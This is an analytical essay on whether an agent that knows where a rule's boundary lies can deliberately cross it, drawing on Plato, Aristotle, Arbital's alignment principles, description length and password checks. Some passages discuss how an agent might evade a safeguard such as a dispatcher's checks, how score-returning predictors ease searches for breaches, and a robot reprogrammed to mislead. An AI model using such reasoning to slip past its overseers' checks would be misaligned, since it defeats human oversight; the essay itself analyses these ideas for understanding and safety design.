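# The Dual-Use Argument about Rules: Does Knowing Where the Boundary Lies Mean Knowing How to Cross It?

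## What the argument says

According to the dual-use argument about rules, an agent that obeys a rule by predicting which of its actions would break it already has the information it would need to break the rule on purpose. An agent here is anything that chooses among actions, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. The idea is old. In Plato's version, the man best placed to tell the truth about a subject is also best placed to lie about it. The idea has come back in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people intend. Engineers in that field teach systems to recognise forbidden behaviour in the hope that the systems will avoid it.

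A restriction is a rule that forbids some of the actions open to an agent, and the boundary is the line between allowed and forbidden actions. A breach is a forbidden action. The violation predictor is whatever part of the agent predicts whether a possible action would be a breach. A safeguard is a mechanism, such as a monitor or an off-switch, that enforces a restriction or limits the damage of a breach.

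### The planner and its table

For example, a delivery company might use software, the planner, to pick a driver's route each morning. The planner has 1,000 candidate routes, and the company has a rule that no driver works more than nine hours. The violation predictor estimates how long each route would take and produces a table that labels 960 routes "allowed" and 40 "breach". A planner could use the same table to obey the rule, by picking from the 960, or to break it, by picking from the 40.

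Let V(r) be 1 if route r would be a breach and 0 otherwise. The obedient planner chooses among routes with V(r) = 0, and the disobedient one among routes with V(r) = 1. Working out all the allowed routes also determines the forbidden ones, because they are the rest of the 1,000.

Put generally, the argument has three premises:

1. An agent that reliably avoids breaches by predicting them can tell breaching actions from allowed ones.
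2. It therefore holds, for at least some action, the information "this would be a breach".
3. An agent that has this information about an action, and can perform the action, can breach on purpose.

From these follows the capacity conclusion: the agent could breach on purpose if it chose to.

Premise 1 depends heavily on the words "reliably" and "by predicting". A planner that picked routes at random would choose an overlong one on only 4% of mornings, and about one time in eight it would get through fifty mornings without a breach. A short clean record is therefore poor evidence that an agent knows where the boundary lies. A long one does not prove it either. Suppose the planner has no table, only a list of 100 routes that someone at the company has checked and approved. It never breaches the rule, yet it has no verdict on the other 900 routes. If it looked for a breach by picking from those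 900, it would find one of the 40 overlong routes about 4.4% of the time, hardly better than picking at random from all 1,000. The argument does not apply to this kind of agent, because the agent obeys by knowing some safe actions, not by knowing the unsafe ones.

Premise 2 is a smaller step. It requires very little information, just a row in a table, and it fails only if the predictor never returns the verdict "breach". The planner's case is easy, though, because every candidate route is already listed, and finding a forbidden one only requires reading down a column.

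Premise 3 depends on what "on purpose" means. A breach is deliberate if the agent chose the action knowing that it was forbidden, and accidental otherwise. An ignorant planner may well send a driver out for ten hours, but it cannot choose that route knowing that it is forbidden. Once the row is in the table, it can. "Can" here means that the planner is able to commit the breach, however unlikely it is to do so, just as a person with a key can open a door that she will never open.

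Understood this way, the capacity conclusion is modest, and it applies to every motorist who uses a speedometer to stay within the speed limit. People who find the argument alarming have usually drawn a stronger conclusion, the danger conclusion, which is that teaching an agent the boundary makes the agent more dangerous. That does not follow from the three premises, as a comparison of three planners shows. The first has no table and picks at random, and it breaches on 4% of mornings, always by accident. The second has the table and no reason to breach, so it never breaches if the table is accurate. The third has the same table and a reason to prefer long routes that is strong enough to settle its choice, so it breaches every morning. The second and third planners have the same knowledge and differ only in motive.

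The danger conclusion therefore needs a fourth premise:

4. The agent has a motive to breach, or stands a real chance of acquiring one.

A motive here is anything in the agent that counts in favour of a breach when it chooses what to do. It need not involve malice or even feeling. If long routes carry more parcels, a planner that scores routes by parcels delivered has a motive. Even with premise 4, the argument does not quite establish the danger conclusion, because the table also eliminates accidental breaches, and that benefit has to be weighed against the deliberate breaches it makes possible.

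*The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) is the closest thing to a published version of the argument. Vanderelst and Winfield, roboticists at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, built a small game for two humanoid robots, one standing in for a human and the other acting as her assistant. The floor had a correct button and an incorrect one, and only the assistant had the information about which was which. About once a second, the assistant's software evaluated five possible actions: do nothing, walk to the left or the right button, or point at the left or the right button. For each action, it predicted where both robots would end up and scored the outcome. When the "human" headed for the incorrect button, the assistant waved its arms and pointed to the correct one.

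To help in this way, the assistant has to predict that the human would go to the wrong button and lose if it pointed there. That prediction is equally useful for helping and for cheating. Vanderelst and Winfield changed only how the assistant scored the outcomes, and got a robot that competed with the human and then one that misled her. They conclude that building ethical robots necessarily makes unethical ones easier to build. The experiment is a very clean demonstration of the capacity conclusion, at least for a toy game. It is weaker support for the danger conclusion, because the experimenters supplied the motive. Vanderelst and Winfield worry about unscrupulous manufacturers and hackers, so they look to legislation for a remedy and think engineering alone cannot provide one.

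### Breaching, breaching deliberately, and getting away with it

Discussions of the argument tend to conflate breaching a rule, breaching it deliberately, and breaching it without being stopped. Suppose roadworks missing from the map lengthen a route from eight hours fifty minutes to nine and a half hours. The planner has breached the rule by accident. Any planner can do that, and the argument adds nothing to that fact. If the planner instead reads a row marked "breach" and sends out that route, it has breached the rule deliberately, which it could not have done without the table.

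Now suppose a dispatcher checks the routes at six each morning and cancels any that run past nine hours. The planner can still knowingly send her one of the 40, but no driver will work the extra time. To get a long route past her, the planner would need to know when she looks, which routes she only skims, and whose estimate of the driving time she trusts, and none of that is in the table. The violation predictor predicts whether an action is forbidden, and an agent could do that perfectly while being hopeless at predicting whether anyone would catch it.

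The gap narrows when a restriction is about a safeguard. If the rule is "do not interfere with the dispatcher's checks", the predictor has to distinguish interfering actions from innocent ones, and its verdicts carry some information about how the checks could fail. Even then, the planner learns only about that safeguard, not about any others behind it. As stated, the argument covers breaches, including deliberate ones, but not successful evasion.

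### The reply, and three routes to safety

The usual reply is that knowledge is harmless without motive. A planner that treats the nine-hour limit as part of its goal will consult the 40 forbidden rows only to avoid them, and would do the same with a far more detailed table. A planner that behaves well only because it lacks the table is already faulty, and the fault will show once somebody gives it one. The most forceful statement of this reply is on Arbital, a reference site where the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set out many of his ideas about alignment. Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety* asks designers to imagine that their system suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome, and to treat any resulting harm as a bug. It faults any program that is "only held in check by lack of knowledge and capability". If NASA engineers found that a rare alignment of planets would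 crash their code and blow up the rocket, they would fix the code even if the alignment were a century off. On this view, safety has to rest on what the agent wants. Yudkowsky writes in *Niceness is the first line of defense* that the first thing to build is an AI that does not want to hurt anyone.

Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* distinguishes three approaches a designer can take, the first of which concerns what the agent wants. Direction means that the system wants to do the right thing in some domain, so a directed system with full Internet access will use it well. Limitation means that the system does not think or act in domains where its designers have not made sure that it wants to do the right thing. If a limited system suddenly receives an Internet feed, it will leave the feed alone because nobody has approved that domain. Opposition means that people try to prevent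 the system from succeeding at the wrong thing, on the assumption that it would do the wrong thing if it could. For example, the designers cut the machine off from every network and put its processors in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, in case it finds a way to transmit.

The delivery company could use any of the three. Under direction, the planner gives overlong routes a poor score because its objective includes keeping drivers rested. Under limitation, another program removes the 40 before the planner sees any routes. Under opposition, the planner looks for the most profitable route among all 1,000, and a filter rejects the answer if it is one of the 40. "Striking out the 40" could describe any of these designs, but some are more worrying than others. The filter comes close to what Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* warns against, which is running a search that may turn up harmful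 plans and relying on a barrier to stop them. Barriers are still worth having, on this account, just as a nuclear power station has a containment shell even though its operators do not plan on a meltdown.

Those who give the reply rely on direction. They are content for the agent to have the whole table. Those who accept the danger conclusion do not trust the agent's motives to stay good, so they are left with limitation, in the form of keeping the boundary out of the agent's reach, and with opposition in case that fails. (Yudkowsky has a related worry of his own, about naming bad outcomes to a system at all.)

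Limitation can come from motive as well as from ignorance, however. An agent can stay out of a domain because it lacks the relevant facts, or because it is disposed not to enter without permission, whatever facts it has. Only the second kind of agent passes the omnipotence test, and it is the kind Arbital recommends, saying that the system should be limited by not wanting to act in newly opened domains. The danger conclusion calls for limitation by ignorance, which may be hard to arrange. Arbital observes that an agent that is good at explaining the world will tend to form a model of its own off-switch, because the off-switch is part of the best explanation. Direction is no easier to arrange, and the same page calls putting the whole principle into practice a major open problem.

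A commenter on Arbital objected to the test, pointing out that an AI system may consist of many interacting parts and that it is ambitious to demand safety even if one part becomes omniscient while the others do not. He thought that whether the demand is worth meeting depends on whether gaps that large are at all likely. A violation predictor is one such part, and a planner might well have a predictor that is much better than the rest of it. Someone replied that a well-designed system would detect the gap and shut itself down safely, which is a reasonable goal but leaves open how to build such a system.

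### What "dual use" means

The argument's name comes from the governance of science and technology. Nuclear energy is the familiar case, since it can be used in both power stations and bombs. In the life sciences, dual-use research is research done for legitimate purposes that yields knowledge, methods or products someone could also use to cause harm. For example, researchers looking for a way to control mice as pests accidentally made the mousepox virus more virulent. Regulators use the phrase "dual use research of concern" only for work that someone could misapply with little or no modification and with serious consequences.

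Rules in this area depend rather little on what the scientist intends. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces a 2024 policy on dual use research of concern, according to ASPR, the federal health-preparedness agency. It denies federal funds to "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The definition lists seven outcomes, including making a biological agent spread more easily or resist treatment. A scientist who seeks none of the seven can still fall under the funding ban if the work has a substantial risk of producing one and could do significant harm to society.

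That makes sense when one person makes the discovery and another misuses it. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, a 2019 paper on the limits of publication, points out that the researcher's intentions shape the design, but the user's may be quite different. Recent writing on alignment uses "dual use" in the same way. *Position* (2026) argues that alignment methods work whatever the purpose, so a government could use them to build a censorship machine. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that techniques which make AI systems predictable and controllable also make them more useful to people planning a catastrophe.

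In all of these cases the knowledge passes to other people, so premise 4 needs little support. Once a method is public, thousands of strangers can use it, and only one of them needs a bad motive. In the argument about rules, the agent that learns the boundary is the same agent that would have to cross it, so the motive must arise within that agent unless somebody tampers with it, as Vanderelst and Winfield did with their robot. The biologist's good intentions offer little protection because others who use the discovery may not share them, whereas the planner's table stays in the same machine as its motives, good or bad.

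## Plato and Aristotle on knowledge of opposites

In Plato's *Hippias Minor* (trans. Harold North Fowler, 1926), Socrates questions Hippias, a travelling teacher who has just lectured on Homer. Hippias thinks that Homer made Achilles truthful and Odysseus a liar, and that the two kinds of man are complete opposites. Socrates sets Homer aside because they cannot question him, and asks what a man needs in order to lie.

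Hippias agrees that a liar needs power, and that liars get it from intelligence and know very well what they are doing. An ignorant man without the power to lie would therefore not be a liar. Socrates says a man has power if he can do a thing when he wishes, barring illness and the like, as Hippias can write Socrates' name. He then turns to arithmetic, at which Hippias excels. Hippias could say what three times seven hundred is more quickly than anyone. If he wished to lie, he could also give a wrong answer every time, whereas an ignorant man who wished to lie would often tell the truth by accident. So the man with the most power to tell the truth about sums also has the most power to lie about them.

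"Often" is too strong for this sum. A man who knew no arithmetic and named a random whole number between 1 and 10,000 would miss 2,100 in 9,999 cases out of 10,000, so he would say false things almost as reliably as Hippias. The point holds better for yes-or-no questions. If someone asks whether three times seven hundred is more than two thousand, a man who tries to lie by guessing will tell the truth half the time. Knowledge therefore helps a wrongdoer less when more of his options are wrong. The delivery planner needs its table to find one of 40 overlong routes among 1,000, but if 960 were overlong, a route picked at random would almost certainly be a breach.

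Socrates repeats the exercise with geometry and astronomy, then challenges Hippias to name any art in which the truthful man and the liar are different people. Hippias knows many arts but cannot think of such an art. Socrates concludes that the truthful man and the liar are the same man, and that Achilles and Odysseus are therefore alike.

This conclusion needs more than Hippias has granted. He agreed that every liar has the power to lie, but Socrates treats him as having agreed to the converse, that everyone with the power to lie is a liar. The converse is false, since most accountants have the power to lie about figures and are not liars. The example does support the capacity conclusion, restricted to speech, that an expert who can dependably tell the truth about a subject can also dependably lie about it. The *Introduction* (2026) to a special issue of the journal *Philosophy* calls Plato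 the first Western philosopher to discuss "two-way powers", meaning single powers to do a thing or its opposite.

### Doing wrong on purpose

Hippias next tries to distinguish Achilles from Odysseus by whether they lie voluntarily. Achilles told Odysseus that he would sail home the next day, but soon afterwards told Ajax that he would keep out of the fighting until Hector reached the ships. Hippias says that Achilles spoke falsely against his will, because the army's misfortunes forced him to stay, whereas Odysseus lies by design. Socrates answers that Odysseus is then the better man, since voluntary liars have turned out to be better than involuntary ones. Hippias protests that the laws are much harder on people who do wrong voluntarily.

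Socrates defends his claim with a series of cases. A runner who runs slowly on purpose is a better runner than one who cannot help it. Anyone would rather have feet that limp only when he wants them to. The archer who misses deliberately has a better mind for archery than the one who misses by mistake, and the doctor who harms patients deliberately knows more medicine than the one who blunders. Socrates then asks whether justice is a power of the soul, or knowledge, or both, and Hippias accepts that it must be one of the three. It follows that the more powerful and wiser soul is more just. That soul is also the one that does wrong voluntarily when it does wrong at all. So whoever does wrong voluntarily, "if there be such a man", must be the good man. Hippias cannot agree, and Socrates replies that he cannot agree with himself either.

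According to the *Introduction*, scholars disagree about whether Plato accepted the result. Some think he did, because Socrates affirms the comparison between virtue and craft on which it rests. Others think the ending is meant to show that the comparison leads to absurdity. The words "if there be such a man" leave open whether such a man exists, and Socrates argues in other dialogues that nobody does wrong willingly. If he is right, the good man is able to do wrong willingly but never does.

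### The guard and the thief

Book I of Plato's *Republic*, in Paul Shorey's 1930 translation, contains a shorter version of the argument. Polemarchus, who is defending the view that justice means helping friends and harming enemies, is asked what a just man is good for in peacetime, and answers that he keeps deposited money safe. Socrates gets him to agree that the boxer best at landing a blow is also best at guarding against one, that whoever knows best how to guard against a disease is also best at passing it on undetected, and that a good guardian of an army is good at stealing the enemy's plans. Socrates concludes that a skilful guardian of anything is also a skilful thief of it, so the just man, being an expert at guarding money, is an expert at stealing it. Polemarchus says he no longer knows what he meant.

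Arithmetic lets Hippias give a false answer whenever he wants, but it doesn't help him make anyone believe it. A guard who has learned to protect a strongroom, by contrast, has learned how thieves get in, which helps him both commit a theft and get away with it. Not all of Plato's examples work as well, though. A boxer could train in defence and never learn to punch, and knowing how to protect one's own camp reveals little about the enemy's plans. Shorey points out that the meaning of the Greek verb shifts between "guarding" and "guarding against" partway through the argument, and he thinks Plato committed the fallacy on purpose.

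In *Dynamic Modalities and Teleological Agency*, Nawar finds three important claims about skill and ability in this book of the *Republic*. Two of them are that skill has a two-way nature and that a skilled person cannot fail at what he attempts. Together, these two claims imply that the just man would succeed if he ever tried to steal the money.

### Aristotle's replies

Aristotle calls the proof in the *Hippias* misleading in his entry on "false" in Book Delta of the *Metaphysics*, a lexicon of philosophical terms. He defines a false man as someone who is good at getting others to believe false accounts and who is also ready with such accounts and fond of them for their own sake. By this definition, Socrates was wrong to count as false anyone who can deceive, because that would include someone skilled at arithmetic who could give a wrong answer every time but never wants to.

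The fondness that Aristotle adds is narrower than a motive as premise 4 uses the term. A merchant who dislikes lying but misstates his weights for profit has a motive to deceive, but he is not a false man by Aristotle's definition. Showing that an agent is not fond of breaking rules would therefore not show that it has no motive to break them.

In the same entry, Aristotle rejects the claim that the willing wrongdoer is better. Socrates had relied on the example of a man who limps willingly, and Aristotle replies that "limping" there means mimicking a limp, which the man does with two sound legs. If a man were willingly lame, he would presumably be worse off than one who was lame against his will, and Aristotle says the same is true of moral character. Socrates' examples work because the runner, the wrestler and the singer keep their ability while they perform badly, but someone who cheats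 a friend on purpose does not remain just while he does it.

Plato's Socrates uses a series of examples to show that knowledge covers opposites. In Book Theta, Aristotle explains why it does. Something hot can only heat, but medicine can produce both health and disease, and he calls powers like medicine rational. A science, he says, consists in an account (*logos*) of what something is, and the same account explains both the thing and its absence, "only not in the same way". Medicine deals with health by its own nature, and with disease only indirectly, by taking health away.

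Campbell (2026), in *Rational Powers and Knowledge of Counterparts in Aristotle*, illustrates this with an ancient definition of health as a due measure of hot and wet elements in the body, which makes disease the lack of due measure. A body can be out of balance in countless ways that have nothing in common except the missing balance, so nobody can define disease in general without mentioning health, though health can be defined without mentioning disease. The nine-hour rule is asymmetric in the same way. A route may take too long because of distance, traffic or too many stops, and these cases are all breaches only because the route isn't finished in nine hours.

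This asymmetry concerns definitions and offers no protection against misuse. To heal, a doctor has to bring the body to one particular balance, but he can harm it by upsetting that balance in any direction. If anything, disease is easier for him to produce than health, even though he knows it indirectly.

Three chapters later, Aristotle asks what decides which of the two a doctor produces. Fire must burn anything flammable it meets when the conditions are right. If medical knowledge worked the same way, a doctor who met a patient would have to produce everything his knowledge covers, making the patient healthy and ill at the same time, which is impossible. So there must be "something else that decides", which Aristotle says is desire or choice (Ross's translation has "will" instead of "choice"). Aristotle uses "choice" to mean a desire that results from deliberating about how to reach an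 end.

Aristotle adds that once an agent with a rational power decisively desires one of the two results, and the circumstances are right, it *must* act. External hindrances are not a further check, because Aristotle includes their absence in the conditions for having the power at all. On this account, "can perform the action" in premise 3 also requires that nothing external prevents the action. If somebody has locked the medicine cupboard, a doctor who wants to poison his patient lacks, for the time being, the power to do so with what is in it.

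### Capacities and characters

Aristotle's point that knowledge needs desire before it produces anything leaves open the claim about justice at the end of the *Hippias Minor*. He answers that claim in Book V, chapter 1 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he distinguishes a capacity or a science, which covers opposites, from a settled state (*hexis*), which does not. Health, for example, is a state that makes a man walk like a healthy man and never like a sick one. Justice, for Aristotle, is also a state, one that disposes people to do what is just and to want it. Socrates had offered Hippias three options, that justice is a power, or knowledge, or both, and on Aristotle's account Hippias should have refused all three.

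In Chapter 5 of Book VI, Aristotle says that in a craft the person who errs willingly is preferable to the one who errs unwillingly, but that in practical wisdom, the excellence of judging well how to act, he is worse, as he is in the virtues. A music teacher who plays a wrong note to let a pupil hear the difference is a better musician than one whose finger slipped, but a man who knowingly ruins his family gives no evidence of good judgment. Socrates' cases are mostly crafts or bodily abilities, so even if every one is sound, they don't show whether virtue follows the same pattern.

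Grgić (2020), in *Aristotle's Rational Powers and the Explanation of Action*, defends a similar limit based on the *Metaphysics*. On his reading, Aristotle's rational powers explain the arts and their exercise, including the teaching of a science, but are not a model for human actions of every kind, such as the exercise of the virtues. He also argues that a rational power is two-sided only as a general ability, and that the power to act here and now, with a particular desire in place, is one-sided.

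This distinction gives the capacity conclusion two readings. A just doctor can poison people in the general sense, since he knows which doses kill. But Aristotle's account of character suggests that he cannot do so this afternoon, given what he wants and how firmly he wants it. The *Introduction* takes that view, saying that the virtue of justice makes it impossible for the just person to do something unjust. Some modern accounts of agents for whom wrongdoing is not an option descend from this idea. Premise 3 uses "can" in the general sense, so the distinction does not refute it, but for the same reason the premise is little help in predicting what the doctor will do.

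### Is medicine a power to make people ill?

Philosophers still disagree about what Aristotle thought the doctor's power was, and the disagreement bears on premise 3. It grew out of a modern debate about what separates agents from everything else. Alvarez (2013), in *Agency and Two-way Powers*, characterises human agency as a two-way power and holds that anyone able to do something is equally able not to do it. Steward (2020), in *Agency as a Two-Way Power*, extends the idea to many other animals. An agent has a two-way power, in her sense, if at a given moment it could either act or not act with everything up to that moment held fixed. Water's power to dissolve copper sulphate is not two-way, because water must dissolve it once the conditions are right.

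Kim Frost has raised a dilemma for two-way powers, if powers are told apart by what they are powers to do. If one description covers both exercises of a two-way power, it is a one-way power under that description. If no description does, it is two one-way powers, such as a power to cry and a power to refrain from crying. Steward replies that the "two ways" are ways events might go, since a singer with the chance to sing may sing or not, and only singing exercises her power to sing. Frost answers the dilemma by returning to Aristotle's doctor. On Frost's reading, medicine is one power to bring about either of two contrary changes, because knowing how to produce health involves grasping an account that also covers its absence, and the doctor can use that account for either end. Charlotte Witt, Stephen Makin and Jonathan Beere, among others, have described rational powers in similar terms.

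According to the *Introduction* to the 2026 special issue, Frost argues in his latest paper that a two-way power requires "systematic knowledge". For a doctor, this means an account of health that is richly connected to such things as body temperature and the uniform state of the body. Frost argues that Aristotle's view has the advantage of explaining why neither of the contrary exercises of a power is an accident relative to that power.

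Campbell thinks this reading attributes too much to the power. On his view, a doctor who exercises medical knowledge is exercising only the ability to think about health or about disease. Much depends on the translation. In W. D. Ross's version, the medical art "can produce both disease and health", while in Campbell's more literal version, medical expertise *is of* health and disease, where "of" could mean either producing them or knowing them.

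He settles on knowing because Aristotle also uses the principle in first philosophy, the study of being as such, where one knowledge covers both members of pairs such as equal and unequal, and similar and dissimilar. First philosophy produces nothing, so there the principle can only concern what a person can think about. The principle holds because the definition of one opposite is part of the definition of the other, as the definition of health is part of that of disease, and not because of anything special about human freedom.

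Production then requires several causes working together. Campbell cites *On the Soul*, where Aristotle says that the contemplating part of the mind does not deal with what to pursue or avoid, and that a person with medical knowledge may still not heal, because something other than knowledge is in control. Desire starts the movement, and deliberation has to connect the account of health with something the doctor can do. Grgić lays out the steps from another passage of the *Metaphysics*. For the patient to be healthy, his body must be in an even state, and for that it must be warm. The doctor reasons this way until he reaches a step he can carry out himself, then works through the steps in reverse until the patient is well.

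Campbell concedes that some of the text favours his opponents. Aristotle calls rational powers "origins of change in something else", which sounds like more than thinking, and he discusses medicine alongside heat, whose exercise is plainly a change. In Ross's translation of the chapter on choice, rational powers "produce contrary effects", though Campbell notes that the Greek may leave the reader to supply the verb. Campbell's reading explains well why Aristotle thinks something other than the rational power must decide. It also has a precedent in Ross, who wrote in 1924 that the same account goes with a desire to cure in one case and a desire to kill in the other. Neither side has a decisive case from the wording alone.

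The two readings bear on premise 3 because they differ over where the capacity for deliberate wrongdoing lies. If Frost is right, it lies in the knowledge itself. Someone who has learned medicine already has the power to make people ill, and a medical school could not teach medicine without also giving students that power. But Frost also requires such knowledge to have rich connections. A list of verdicts, such as a planner's table of overlong routes, has none, so it would not be a two-way power in his sense even if it were accurate.

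If Campbell is right, the capacity belongs to the whole agent, and knowledge contributes only a starting point for deliberation. He still accepts that a doctor can bring about either result, so the conclusion about capacity stands. But it now depends more on the clause "and can perform the action", which has to cover the means and the ability to find them. A person might know what disease is and lack both. Someone worried about poisonings could then hope to remove one of the other causes without changing what the doctor knows. Steward's two-way powers are the least relevant to the argument. An animal that has never heard of a rule can act or not act, and so can break or keep the rule, but this power doesn't enable it to break the rule knowingly.

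### What guarantees the character?

On either reading, Aristotle's answer refutes the idea that knowledge determines which action a person takes. If it did, a doctor, who knows both how to heal and how to harm, would have to do both at once. This is a good argument, and it applies to any agent whose knowledge covers both an act and its opposite. Something else must settle which of the two the agent does. The argument doesn't establish what that is, though Aristotle's wider psychology identifies it as desire or choice. It does show that "he is a kind of thief" doesn't follow from "he knows how to steal".

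It gives no way to be sure of the desire. Aristotle says that virtuous acts must proceed from "a firm and unchangeable character", as the *Introduction* quotes the *Nicomachean Ethics*, but this only defines what counts as a virtuous act. If a man of long good standing takes the money, we can keep the definition and say that his character was less firm than we thought. He will still have taken the money, using all the skill he learned by guarding it. Aristotle also says that people acquire their characters by practice, doing just acts until they do them readily. Such practice is a plausible cause of a firm character, but it does not prove that a person has one.

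Medieval philosophers took up this difficulty by asking whether the will must follow the intellect's final judgment about what is best. The *Introduction* illustrates the question with the apostle Peter, who concludes out of fear that he had better deny Christ. Intellectualists, such as Godfrey of Fontaines and, on one reading, Thomas Aquinas, held that Peter's choice must follow his judgment. Voluntarists, such as John Duns Scotus, held that he could still choose not to deny Christ. If the intellectualists are right, guaranteeing good judgment would guarantee good choices. On Scotus's view it would not, because the will is free to reject good judgments as well as bad ones.

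The problem becomes practical when a city has to choose a treasurer. Socrates warns that the person best at guarding money is also the best at stealing it. Aristotle can reply that a just treasurer will not steal, because justice is a state that does not produce its opposite. But the city knows the candidates only by their conduct, and a just man and a thief waiting for a larger deposit would both leave the money untouched for twenty years.

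## Recognising a breach and being able to produce one

An agent that can recognise a breach can't always produce one. A bank clerk may be able to spot a forged note at a glance without knowing how to make one, although Socrates assumed that whoever knows how to guard money also knows how to steal it. The delivery planner doesn't have this problem, because its table already pairs every route with a verdict. Most agents have no such table. They can judge an action when it is presented to them, but premise 3 concerns an agent that has already identified a particular action, knows it is forbidden and can perform it. Going from judging actions to producing a forbidden one takes work, and the amount varies enormously from one rule to another.

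### A few extra lines of code

In principle, it is easy to turn any violation predictor V into a program that produces a breach, given a way to list the possible actions. The program runs V on each action in turn until V classifies one as a breach, then prints that action and stops. If there is a breach on the list, the program will eventually print one. It is only a few lines longer than V, and those extra lines are the same whether V covers a speed limit or a country's entire tax law.

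Description length makes the point exact. The description length of an object, or its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Let K(V) be the description length of the predictor and K(b) that of the first breach on the list. Then

K(b) ≤ K(V) + c,

where c is the length of the loop and the listing method, and does not depend on what V forbids. If the predictor takes up ten million bits and the loop two thousand, the program that produces a breach is 0.02% longer than the one that merely recognises breaches. The relation does not run the other way. Somebody who knows that one particular route takes ten hours cannot reconstruct the planner's whole table from that fact. Measured like this, recognising breaches in general takes more information than producing one.

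The case is stronger if the agent obeys by testing its options, because such an agent already runs the loop. It takes a candidate action, checks it with V, and moves on to the next one if the verdict is "breach". A programmer could make it look for breaches just by swapping the two verdicts.

### What the search costs

Description length does not measure running time. Suppose a share p of actions are breaches, and the program picks actions at random until it finds one. Let T be the average number of tries it needs. It always makes one try, and with probability 1 − p that try fails and the program is back where it started. So T = 1 + (1 − p)T, which gives T = 1/p. For the planner, p = 0.04, so the program needs 25 tries on average, but it would need a million if only one action in a million were a breach.

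A million tries take about 17 minutes with a predictor that needs a thousandth of a second for each, but nearly two years with one that has to run a one-minute simulation each time. Many actions are sequences of smaller ones, and the number of possible sequences multiplies with each step. A plan with twenty steps and ten options at each step can take 10^20 forms. If only one of them is a breach, a program that checks a billion plans a second without repeating any will take about 1,600 years on average to find it.

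The same loop finishes quickly when it searches for an allowed action instead of a breach. It needs 1/(1 − p) tries on average, which is 1.04 for the planner and almost exactly one when breaches are one in a million. In the second case, finding a breach takes about a million times as long as finding an allowed action, even though the two programs differ by a single word.

The computer scientist Leonid Levin devised a version of description length that accounts for time by adding the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. This measure can still mislead here. A million tries add only about 20 bits, and the 10^20 plans about 66, which is very little compared with a predictor of ten million bits. But each bit added for time represents a doubling of the running time, and 66 doublings turn a billionth of a second into more than two thousand years. The description-length argument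 is correct that someone would have to add little code to the predictor, but it doesn't establish whether the resulting program would finish in time to be useful.

### What a password check contains

A website can check a password without storing it. When a user chooses a password, the site runs it through a function that turns any text into a string of fixed length, and stores only that string. At each login, the site runs the function on whatever the user types and compares the result with the stored string.

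This works because the function is easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, very hard to reverse. Cryptographers call a function f one-way if a computer can quickly work out f(x) from x, but no fast program, given f(x) for a random x, has more than a negligible chance of finding any input that produces the same result.

Suppose the password is twelve characters, each chosen at random from the 94 on an ordinary keyboard. There are about 5 × 10^23 possibilities. A thief who had stolen the site's stored string and could test a trillion guesses a second would need about 7,500 years on average to find the password. The description-length argument still applies in full, because the check and a short loop together make a program that would eventually print the password or another entry the site would accept. The check therefore contains the password in the sense that it determines which entries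 are right, but not in a form a thief could use in practice.

Premise 2, that the agent holds the information "this would be a breach" about at least some action, relies on an ambiguity between these two senses. If the agent obeys a rule against entering somebody else's account and has only the site's check, it has a procedure that would return "breach" for the right entry, but it doesn't have the entry itself. The capacity conclusion requires an actual action, and for a rule like this the agent may never find one.

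However, this shows little about ordinary rules. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and cryptographers rely on candidates that they had to design with great care and that have survived decades of attack. The nine-hour rule wasn't designed to be hard to break, and a planner could deliberately breach it by adding stops to a route until it took ten hours.

### What removes the protection

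Even a good one-way function gives no protection if the list of possibilities is short. Many people use one of a few thousand common passwords, and an attacker who tries those first will often get in within a second. The robot that Vanderelst and Winfield built had only five actions to evaluate, so it could check them all on each round, and being able to recognise the misleading action was practically the same as being able to find it.

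The gap between recognising a breach and producing one also disappears when the predictor returns a score instead of a yes or no. If the website, on rejecting a password, also reported how many of the twelve characters were correct, an attacker could change one character at a time and keep whatever raised the count. She would need at most 94 tries for each position, or 1,128 in all, instead of about 10^23. The check would still accept only the same password, but she could now learn from each rejection whether her last change had helped.

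Many real predictors are like this. The planner's predictor estimates driving time in hours and only then compares it with the nine-hour limit, so it shows that a route of eight hours fifty minutes is closer to a breach than one of six hours. Predictors that engineers train from examples also usually return a number, such as the probability of a breach. If the predictor is a neural network, a single standard calculation shows how that number would respond to a small change in each feature of the action, and it takes only a few times as much computation as the number itself. The search then depends on whether a path of rising scores leads to a breach, rather than on how rare breaches are. There may be no such path, since a search can get stuck on a local peak where every small change lowers the score.

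A search guided by a score can also lead to false alarms. Suppose one action in a million is a breach, and the predictor catches every breach but also wrongly marks one allowed action in a thousand. An agent that wants to obey can avoid every marked action and still have 99.9% of the allowed actions open to it. If an agent that wants to breach picks marked actions at random, only about one in a thousand will be a real breach. Picking the actions with the highest scores may work even less well, because it favours those that the predictor overrates most. A predictor can be excellent for avoiding rare breaches but rather poor for finding them. False alarms are a much smaller problem for the planner, whose breaches are common. If its predictor wrongly marked one allowed route in a hundred, about four out of five marked routes would still be real breaches.

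### Staying well inside the boundary

An agent can also obey a rule without being able to recognise breaches, if it keeps to a smaller set of actions that it knows are allowed. A driver who never goes above 20 miles an hour, the lowest limit in her city, will never speed, even if she doesn't know whether 35 would be legal on the road she is using. Similarly, the planner with 100 approved routes can't tell whether an unlisted route would be a breach, because the route may be missing either because it is too long or because nobody has checked it.

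An agent that keeps to an approved list gives up every other allowed action, which for this planner means 860 routes out of 960. How much profit the company loses depends on how somebody drew up the list. If approval had nothing to do with profit, the best of the 100 approved routes would rank on average between ninth and tenth among all 960 allowed routes (961/101), and the company might hardly notice. But a cautious checker would probably approve short routes first, and if long routes carry more parcels, the list would leave out the most profitable ones. Similarly, the driver who keeps to 20 gives up the higher speeds allowed on a motorway.

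Approving more routes leaves fewer permitted ones off the list, but it also gradually reveals the boundary. All 40 breaches stay off the list, so they make up a growing share of the unlisted routes.

| Approved routes | Allowed routes given up | Breaches among unlisted routes | Average random tries to hit a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 860 (90%) | 4.4% | 22.5 |
| 500 | 460 (48%) | 8% | 12.5 |
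| 900 | 60 (6%) | 40% | 2.5 |
| 950 | 10 (1%) | 80% | 1.25 |
| 960 | 0 | 100% | 1 |

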